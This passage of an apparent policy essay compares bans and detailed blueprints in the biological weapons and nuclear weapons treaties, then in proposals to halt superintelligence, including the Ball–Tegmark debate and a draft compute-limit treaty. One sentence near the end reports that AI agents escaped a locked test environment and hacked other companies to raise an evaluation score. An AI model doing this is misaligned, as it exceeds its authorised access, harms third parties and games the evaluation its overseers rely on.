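In November 1971 a minister told Parliament that the final text covered much the same ground as Britain's draft but stemmed "directly from a Soviet redraft" (Hansard, 1971). He called it the best available compromise. So British officials chose the scope, Soviet officials supplied most of the words, and the two superpowers settled the rest. The scientists who had signed the petition had no part in the drafting.

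| Subject | British drafts, 1969–70 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins | Added in August 1970 | Included |
| Use in war | Banned expressly | Left to the 1925 protocol |
| Research aimed at making weapons | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Complaint that somebody has used the weapons | The UN Secretary-General investigates | Goes to the Security Council |
| Complaint of any other breach | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |
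| Help for a state that is attacked | Promised | Promised, if the Security Council finds the state in danger |

The change in the fourth row matters most. Britain had attached to its draft convention a draft Security Council resolution authorising the Secretary-General in advance to investigate any complaint of use. Later investigations would have needed no further vote. Under the final convention, the Council decides on each complaint separately, and any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or its allies. The convention's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), calls the final text weaker than the British draft on this point.

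Governments later repaired part of the damage by other means. In 1996 the convention's members declared that using biological weapons would violate it, according to the American research organisation NTI. In the late 1980s the General Assembly and the Security Council gave the Secretary-General a standing power, attached to the 1925 protocol, to investigate alleged use. This power was close to what Britain had asked for in 1969.

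The Council procedure had its first real test in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Two members voted for the investigation, three voted against and ten abstained.

### Why officials did without inspections

Britain's own draft contained no routine inspections. Mulley told the Geneva conference that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". Medicine needs the same agents, he said, and a government could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in a building the size of a small house or a large garage.

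The treaty's definition adds to the difficulty. It bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing specific agents. A newly discovered agent therefore falls under the ban automatically, but an inspector who finds an agent has to work out what somebody intended to do with it.

American officials also thought the weapons were of little military use. The Nixon Foundation says the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that they were unnecessary. Meselson told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had little hesitation once he had the Council's long memorandum. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Meselson had argued that it made no sense for a rich country to pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer ones could copy.

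So the United States decided to destroy its stocks whether or not anyone signed a treaty, and it didn't need to know that the Soviets were complying. A council in the orchard town could ban K without an inspector on similar grounds if nearly all the growers had already stopped buying it. One grower might keep a few cans in a shed, but the others would lose little by that. The Soviet Union turned out to be violating the biological weapons ban on a much larger scale.

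### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, at about the same time as it was expanding its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, to work alongside the defence ministry's laboratories. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed some 60,000 people at dozens of sites, according to the higher estimates.

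In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States charged that the Soviet Union might have breached the ban, but it never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Scientists disagreed about the evidence, and Meselson thought for years that the meat explanation was plausible. After the Soviet Union broke up, he took a team to the city, and in 1994 they concluded that the outbreak had come from the military site.

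The British procedure for complaints would probably not have helped. It covered attacks on another state, and this was an accident at home.

People who had worked in the programme revealed its scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders raised his account with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They left convinced that the programme was real, though their hosts denied it. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States the same year.

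Britain, Russia and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits stopped within a few years, and outsiders never inspected the main Russian military laboratories. This is why NTI says only that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. In 2024 the US State Department still assessed that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Mulley had worried about a weapon made in a garage, but the biggest known violation was industrial in scale. A duty to declare large facilities and accept visits might have made it much harder to hide, even if visits could never find every small laboratory. The 1991 visits suggest some limits to what inspectors can achieve, since trained experts who already had a defector's account could not get their hosts to admit anything.

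Two other governments had secret programmes in these years. South Africa, a party to the convention since 1975, ran one in the 1980s and early 1990s. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. In 1995 it admitted its offensive programme to UN inspectors, whose powers under the ceasefire went well beyond those in any disarmament treaty.

### A complete draft, rejected

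By the early 1990s many governments had changed their minds about inspections. In September 1993 an expert group reported 21 possible measures, on site and off, some of which it thought would strengthen the convention. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025), who followed this work as members of civil society, describe the group's mandate as an agreement to negotiate ways of strengthening the convention.

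Talks began in January 1995. In spring 2001 the chairman produced a complete text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant facilities, and a new international organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations. It was a full blueprint, and delegates had worked on details as small as the definition of a vaccine.

The United States rejected the protocol that July. The Bush administration argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, and that inspectors could expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and biotechnology companies. Its objection was partly the one Mulley had raised earlier, that too many harmless buildings look like weapons facilities.

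Other governments had helped to stall the talks. Russia and Ukraine proposed setting threshold quantities for agents, which critics feared would make smaller amounts look legal. Several developing countries wanted limits on export controls, and the exporting countries refused. Negotiators had to settle all of these disputes by consensus. Supporters of the protocol could have gone ahead without the Americans, as governments backing the landmine ban did in 1997, but an inspection system without the largest biotechnology industry would have been much less useful than a landmine ban without one army.

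Diplomats and scientists had spent six years writing a verification plan, so the lack of one does not explain why verification stayed out of the convention after 2001. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025), a network that reports on the convention's meetings, says that governments have not thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since 1993.

The remaining measures are mostly voluntary. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and past programmes. By December 2025, 117 had done so that year, the sixth record in a row according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, but that is only about six in ten members. The convention's secretariat has four staff, compared with about 500 at the organisation that inspects chemical plants and stockpiles.

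### The working group in late 2026

In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to put verification back on the agenda. They set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific developments and help for poorer countries, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

On inspections, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes only a further working group, which would develop verification measures and report to the review conference expected in 2032. If members kept to this schedule and adopted whatever the new group recommended, the convention would get its first inspection rules about sixty years after it opened for signature. In August 2026 the chairman suggested that the 2027 conference might put some of the current Working Group's recommendations into effect at once, to avoid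 the wait.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had settled almost all the points about verification that the new group should discuss. But the agreement is provisional until delegates adopt the whole report, which any member can block. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December the whole process "risks imploding".

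The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, but China had called in November 2025 for a binding protocol with verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls, which were also disputed in the 1990s, as deeply contested.

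The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates to reach consensus that week. He warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He also pointed out that the convention has no way to verify compliance.

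### Did the ban fail?

People who think a ban needs a working mechanism have a strong case here. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member, and the treaty's own procedures played no part in exposing it. Nearly 190 states have joined, but their membership reveals very little about whether they comply. Efforts to add a mechanism have been going on for more than thirty years. This should worry campaigners who plan to win a simple ban first and get inspections afterwards, because once governments have the ban they are under much less pressure to accept the more demanding inspections.

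Until 1968, governments negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Banning chemical weapons took two decades longer, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has declarations, inspectors and a permanent organisation. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, under international supervision. Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, but the convention gave other governments an impartial body that could establish what had happened.

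Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, when no treaty yet banned possessing them. If Britain had kept chemical and biological weapons together in the negotiations, there might have been no biological weapons treaty in those years either.

On the opposite reading, the convention established a norm that most governments follow without being checked. The BioWeapons Prevention Project argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. No government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons. The Soviet Union lied about its programme, which it would have had less reason to do if nobody had cared about the ban.

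The evidence that the ban ended existing programmes is weaker than it looks. NTI lists seven countries that had programmes during the Second World War. Germany's and Japan's ended with their defeat in 1945, Canada, France and Britain closed theirs in the 1950s, and the United States gave up its own in 1969. Only the Soviet programme was still running when the convention opened for signature, and it grew. The convention may have stopped the other six governments from starting again, or more countries from starting at all, but nobody can count programmes that never began. Those governments may instead have held back because their generals found the weapons unattractive, as Nixon's advisers did.

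The strongest evidence for the norm comes from the end of the Soviet programme. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could tell Gorbachev that his government was breaking a treaty it had signed. Without the convention, the programme would have been secret but lawful, as the American programme was before 1969. Yeltsin's order to end the programme followed the collapse of the Soviet Union as well as this pressure, so we can't credit the treaty alone.

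It is harder to show that the ban did the harm that critics expect from unworkable restrictions. Western governments had given up their weapons for their own reasons before they signed, and they kept their defensive research. The main danger was that a government that trusted the treaty might neglect vaccines and surveillance. A similar treaty would be far more dangerous for a technology that its members still wanted, because each would have reason to cheat and to fear that the others were cheating.

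## A full blueprint against a short ban: nuclear weapons

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and none of them is preparing to give them up. Since the 1990s campaigners have tried two ways of changing this. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors published a full draft treaty with deadlines and inspectors. In the 2010s many of the same organisations asked instead for a short ban that other governments could adopt without the nuclear powers, and in 2017 they got it. Of the campaigns in the record, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison of a blueprint and a simple ban.

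In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union began to dispute whether checks or a ban should come first, a disagreement that later held up the test ban. That June the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international control agency before anyone destroyed existing bombs. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed an immediate ban, with a convention to follow. The Soviets objected that the American approach would preserve an American monopoly (Williams 2026, *On Theories of Change*).

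### The model convention

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that governments have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to complete the negotiations. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group, responded by organising the drafting of a treaty. It worked with the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA), International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the International Network of Engineers and Scientists Against Proliferation (INESAP).

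In *Taking the Law Seriously*, Weiss (2011), one of the drafters, recalls months of sometimes heated meetings in which some members played sceptics. The drafters didn't expect governments to sign their text as it stood, but wanted to show that a treaty was feasible, which is the kind of proof that Silva's argument about health care requires of reformers. IPPNW's *Security and Survival* (1999) criticised the nuclear powers for lacking even "a rough plan of how to get there", and offered the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to fill the gap.

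The group released the model in April 1997, and the United Nations circulated it that November at Costa Rica's request. The sponsoring groups, IALANA, INESAP and IPPNW, published a revision in *Securing our Survival* (2007), and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted that version to the United Nations. It fills more than 80 pages of the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008), with 19 articles, 80 numbered definitions and an optional protocol for countries that also want to give up nuclear power. It would eliminate nuclear weapons in five phases.

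| Deadline after entry into force | Main steps | Warheads left to Russia and the United States, each | Warheads left to China, France and Britain, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Declare all weapons, materials and facilities; disable the weapons; stop production | No limit | No limit |
| 2 years | Take weapons off deployment and warheads off missiles | No limit | No limit |
| 5 years | Destroy most warheads and all missiles that could carry them | 1,000 | 100 |
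| 10 years | Destroy most of the rest | 50 | 10 |
| 15 years | Destroy all remaining warheads | 0 | 0 |

The executive council of a new agency could allow other states with nuclear weapons to keep small and shrinking stocks in the meantime. If one government needed more time for a phase, any other could ask for a similar extension, so no state would have to disarm while a rival delayed.

The agency would check compliance through declarations, satellite photographs, sensors, and routine and surprise inspections. People who knew of a violation would have a duty to report it and a right to asylum if they did. These checks would matter more as arsenals shrank. A government that hid 20 warheads when the limit was 1,000 would have 2% more than it was allowed. At a limit of 50 it would have 40% more, and once every other country had reached zero it would be the only nuclear power.

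Yet the drafters left out the Verification Annex, which was supposed to set detailed standards for these checks, the part of the plan that sceptical governments cared about most. They also put square brackets around wording that some of them disputed or that had alternatives, including most of the deadlines and warhead limits.

Weiss also criticised the phases. Governments could reassemble disabled weapons, perhaps within hours, and the stocks left after ten years could still kill on an enormous scale. He feared that such a long process might become "a progression to infinity". A broad demand for abolition would have avoided that criticism, but it would not have revealed the problem.

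### What governments did with it

The model did get governments' attention. In March 1998 policymakers from seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, discussed it at a retreat in India, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre, a New Zealand peace group. In 2008 Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, called it "a good point of departure". Each year from 1996 the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. In December 2009, 124 governments voted in favour, including China, India and Pakistan, although those three gave up little by voting for talks that the United States and Russia would refuse.

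Talks on the convention never started. The United States opposed any fixed timetable, and in 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, described the goal as a world free of nuclear weapons "someday, in some century". Many of the convention's supporters also wanted to negotiate only in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and had not agreed on a programme of work for about fifteen years.

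The model's rule on entry into force gave the nuclear powers another veto. The convention would take effect only after the nuclear weapon states, the other states with nuclear weapons programmes and at least 65 states in total had ratified it. The drafters put "all" in brackets before "Nuclear Weapons States". The 1996 test ban treaty has a similar rule and has still not entered into force.

### The case for leaving the nuclear powers out

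IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007, and ICAN at first supported the convention. So did Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Weapons Convention* praised the model for making "concrete and tangible" what had been academic. At the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), campaigners still argued for the convention in Johnson and Loretz's statement *The path to a nuclear-free world*.

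The NPT, in force since 1970, obliges its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline. Thakur (2018) calls the legal force of that obligation contentious and arguably weak. The treaty's 2010 review conference adopted a 64-action plan. By early 2014, the five nuclear powers inside the NPT had mostly produced work on a glossary of nuclear terms.

By then other governments had begun to talk about what the weapons do to people. The 2010 review had expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using them. Sixteen governments signed a joint statement on these consequences in 2012, and 125 signed one in late 2013. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014.

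The British group Article 36, working with Reaching Critical Will, then set out the new strategy in *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014). The paper argued that the model convention left the nuclear powers to lead the process, which they had no interest in doing, and that a ban could go ahead without them. The ban would prohibit the use, development, production, stockpiling, transfer, deployment and financing of nuclear weapons, and leave the procedures for destroying the weapons until later.

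Article 36 left out the procedures for two reasons. A government that disliked the treaty could use any detail as an excuse not to join. The nuclear powers would also have a particular interest in shaping the rules for dismantling their own weapons, so those rules were better written with them. This is a principled case for campaigners not to supply a plan, since it leaves the work to the people who know the warheads.

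A ban would also give other governments something to do. Members could not help anyone make or use the weapons, so an ally of the United States that joined would have to give up American nuclear protection. Investors might also sell their shares in the manufacturers. Article 36 rejected a ban on use alone because such a ban might make possession look legitimate.

The precedents for a short ban were uneven. The landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions showed that willing governments could negotiate outside a deadlocked forum. Article 36 also pointed out that work on the Chemical Weapons Convention continued after its adoption, but the adopted text already contained detailed inspection rules. Leaving verification of disarmament almost entirely to later meetings was much riskier.

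Reaching Critical Will's *It's time to ban nuclear weapons* (2014) records that ICAN called on governments in September 2014 to start negotiating a ban. The demand was specific, but governments did not necessarily agree on what it meant. *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) before the talks, doubted that supporters and opponents meant the same thing by a ban.

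### Negotiating the ban in 2017

The General Assembly voted in 2016 to begin negotiations. It decided by majority vote, which avoided the veto that had blocked the Conference on Disarmament. The nuclear powers stayed away from the talks. Article 36 called this a boycott, but Williams, who interviewed American officials, disputes that the nuclear powers coordinated one.

Elayne Whyte Gómez, a diplomat from Costa Rica, presided over the conference. Governments set out their views in March 2017, and she issued the first draft in May. It was much shorter than the model convention, which Costa Rica had earlier brought to the United Nations. It is unclear how much of the draft's wording came from her, her staff or other governments.

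Campaigners supplied ideas before and after the draft. In *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, Acheson (2017) listed principles and elements for the treaty in time for the March session. Acheson thanked Alexander Glaser and Zia Mian, Princeton scientists who study nuclear verification, and John Burroughs and John Loretz, who had both worked on the 2010 statement supporting the full convention. In June, Reaching Critical Will published a response to the first draft.

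The final treaty includes some of the campaign's main requests, such as duties to assist victims and clean up contaminated land, and a ban on helping others with forbidden acts. It also forbids threats to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention financing, which the 2014 paper proposed banning. But the landmine treaty already contained duties towards survivors, and several regional treaties banned nuclear weapons, so the campaign's papers were not the only possible source of the treaty's provisions.

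Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to UNIDIR's *The New Treaty Taking Stock* (2017). ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn. The treaty has 20 articles and needed only 50 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in January 2021.

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can destroy its weapons first and then let an international authority verify this. South Africa did something similar before the treaty existed, when it dismantled six bombs in secret and later let inspectors examine its records. Or a state can join while still armed, but it must then take its weapons out of service at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them under verification.

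The treaty left its members to set the deadline for destroying the weapons and name the authority later. At their first meeting in 2022, members set a deadline of ten years with a possible extension of five, so the maximum is 15 years, as in the model. They also set up a scientific advisory group that included Mian. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that governments were still seeking arrangements for verifying disarmament when the first review conference opened on 30 November 2026.

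### Comparing the results

| Measure | Model convention | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Governments never negotiated it | 122 governments voted for it in 2017 |
| Participation | None | 75 parties and 26 further signatories |
| Compliance | No rules in force to obey | No party has nuclear weapons, but none had any when it joined |
| Effect | No known reduction in weapons | No known reduction in weapons; effect on attitudes disputed |

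The ban treaty clearly did better on adoption and participation (membership figures from allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN report on the review conference). Neither approach has achieved much compliance or had much effect. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, and neither have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection (Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026)).

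More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the UN expects the total to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The nine nuclear-armed governments spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*.

### Does a ban without nuclear powers prove anything?

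Critics answer that the treaty gained members because it required almost nothing of them. Most had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and regional nuclear-free zones covered 115 countries by 2014. Article 36 itself said that such countries would be reaffirming an existing commitment by promising not to possess the weapons. In the orchard town, this would be like 75 households that had never sprayed K signing a pledge against it while the nine growers who used it refused.

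The Biden administration and the French government said in 2022 that the treaty was "at odds with the existing nonproliferation and disarmament architecture". Williams, writing for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks the treaty's focus on pressuring democracies looks "tone-deaf" while authoritarian governments cooperate. A campaign can shame a government only if voters and journalists are free to join in. But Williams also credits the treaty with bringing new momentum to nuclear diplomacy and warns Washington against ignoring it.

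Supporters expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons less respectable, so that investors, allies and eventually the nuclear powers find them harder to defend. They do not claim that it removes warheads directly. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* also says the treaty won't eliminate any weapons by itself but can strengthen the norm against using them. At the review conference in December 2026, members adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

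Article 36 argued before the talks that opposition from the nuclear powers showed they expected a ban to hurt. This is weak evidence, because a government might also oppose a treaty it thought would damage the NPT or divide its alliances. The financial evidence is also ambiguous. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was already avoiding manufacturers of nuclear weapons before the ban existed, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. Rising spending doesn't refute the supporters, since they expected attitudes to change first. Their theory would be easier to test if they had said how long this should take, or which allied government they expected to join first.

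### What else changed

Besides the shorter text, the political circumstances were different in 2017. Governments had the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as precedents, three humanitarian conferences had brought many of them together on the subject, and frustration with the NPT had grown. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened that was closed in 1997. The model might have attracted more support if its drafters had released it in 2014.

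The campaigners were also more experienced, and some had spent years defending the convention. The model convention may have helped the ban by familiarising diplomats with the idea of a complete prohibition. It also let Article 36 tell doubters that nuclear powers willing to disarm could use existing procedures. So the ban campaign in effect started with a plan, and a movement without one might have had a harder time.

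The biggest difference was whose consent each treaty needed. A short ban with the model's entry-into-force rule would still not be in force without the nuclear powers. The model let willing states waive that rule and be bound early, so in principle a hundred non-nuclear governments could have adopted the long text among themselves, but most of it dealt with dismantling weapons they didn't have. Leaving out the blueprint made it easier to go ahead without the nuclear powers, but none of them has joined.

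## Calls to halt or slow advanced AI

Campaigners against nuclear weapons published a full draft treaty in 1997, and governments adopted a short ban twenty years later. For superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, a short demand got attention before a detailed plan did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

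More than 50,000 people signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads FLI, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That is a generous reading, since someone can dislike the status quo and still want the technology.

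This broad demand included conditions for lifting the ban, but the signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed or the public was persuaded. They also interpreted the text differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

In March 2023 FLI had made a more specific demand, in a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks the letter did lasting damage because opponents still use it to mock anyone who warns about AI, as if they all wanted that pause. This is one blogger's impression, and he signed the 2025 Statement. But the Townsend movement had a similar problem with its $200 pension, which opponents kept citing against more modest bills.

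### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the Statement counterproductive. He said that any version precise enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign". He gave his reasons in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted.

Ball first argued that restricting superintelligence, like regulating aircraft or medicines, would take a law, and that the law would have to define superintelligence. He thought any definition would also cover things people want. As an example, he imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and sped up several sciences, and that wrote code and reasoned about law better than anyone alive. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers that worry Tegmark.

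Ball then argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do this research. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", which Ball considered dangerous in itself. He also doubted that enough countries would cooperate.

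FLI's own wording shows the difficulty of defining superintelligence. The Statement defines it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release defines it as outperforming them on "most" of them. A company might build a system that meets the second definition years before one that meets the first.

### Stating the goal before the method

The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can say what they want before anyone has worked out how to do it. A vague statement shows people that many others care, and specific plans can follow. In the orchard town, forty households might each dislike the spraying but keep quiet because each thinks it is alone. A petition headed "Ban K" would end that silence even if nobody had drafted a by-law. Alexander also challenged Ball's assumptions about how a ban would work, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse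 than doing nothing.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the Statement is not a policy, since nobody needs a statutory definition to sign a petition, but it does not show that anyone could write the law afterwards.

Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery up to a point. He said he would have kept silent if the signatories had written only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about safety because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had supposed that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. If he would have done so, his objection is a small example of what Article 36 feared in the nuclear campaign, that any added detail gives doubters something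 to object to.

Tegmark said that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. He is right, but that affects whether a ban would work, not whether people may ask for one. Reformers could leave the definitions to lawmakers. This was easier because an age limit is a number and inspectors can see young children at work. Nobody has a comparably simple test for superintelligence, and the comparison does not address Ball's worries about testing and monopoly.

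### Licensing without a definition

In the debate, Tegmark argued that the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to convince independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small. The experts would work at an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines. Companies might have to show that a system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, and that they could keep a very powerful system under control. A company would not get approval until it made its case.

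Tegmark pointed to thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. The sensible response was to make companies test for all kinds of side effects, instead of banning drugs that cause that one defect. He wrongly said the drug had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies. The FDA had refused to approve it and most of the victims were in other countries, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

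Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime instead of a ban. He added that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker, for example, has to show that the parts meet technical standards, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, but not that the plane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. He expected a regulator with such a broad scope to end up forbidding models that put people out of work, and established industries to use the regulator "as a cudgel" against change.

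Tegmark replied that governments can ask for an overall failure rate and leave the engineering to the company. He said that American law requires the builder of a nuclear reactor to calculate, before construction starts, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

Licensing removes the need to define superintelligence, but lawmakers must still specify which systems need a licence. Tegmark suggested any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which would require someone to choose the experts. Manheim's 2023 proposal avoided that choice by using a size threshold. Tegmark's scheme also omits the Statement's demand for public buy-in, since the FDA doesn't poll the public before approving a drug.

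The comparison with medicines does not answer Ball's point about testing. A drug company makes its product and gives it to volunteers before it gets a licence, whereas a superintelligence might do its damage during the trial. Reactors are a better model, because engineers calculate the risks before they build one. But those calculations rely on a detailed understanding of how reactors fail, and nobody can yet make similar ones for an AI system.

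Ball's alternative of building the system and testing it in a constrained setting also has problems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

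Tegmark has a partial answer to the concern about monopoly. If any company that met the standard could get a licence, a country would not need a single approved developer. But a national licence would not bind other countries, and Ball expected the cartel to come from a system for binding them.

The two men disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases. If somebody used a company's model to start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover very little of their losses. He accepted that such risks justify public policy beyond liability, and preferred measures aimed at particular dangers rather than one large regulator.

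### A draft treaty

Campaigners at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, have written much of what the Statement left out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of the institute's researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), cites the Statement, describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice, and includes the full text of an example treaty.

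They would regulate the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train another on that scale.

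This answers Ball's objection that nobody can define what to ban, since a number of operations is easy to write into a statute. It also confirms his fear that a usable definition would catch systems people want. The authors accept that drawback. They argue that nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and that setting the threshold too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

To enforce the thresholds, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

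Rough arithmetic explains the limit. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the size at which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the size at which a run is prohibited.

A fixed limit on computing would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering,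 whistleblowers and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who have the relevant skills.

Verification would require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report what a chip is doing. The inspectors' task would be easier than in biology, because a large AI project needs thousands of expensive chips, while the same small laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The politics look harder, because in 1963 the superpowers could not agree on a number of inspections between three and seven a year, and this treaty would put foreign inspectors in data centres permanently.

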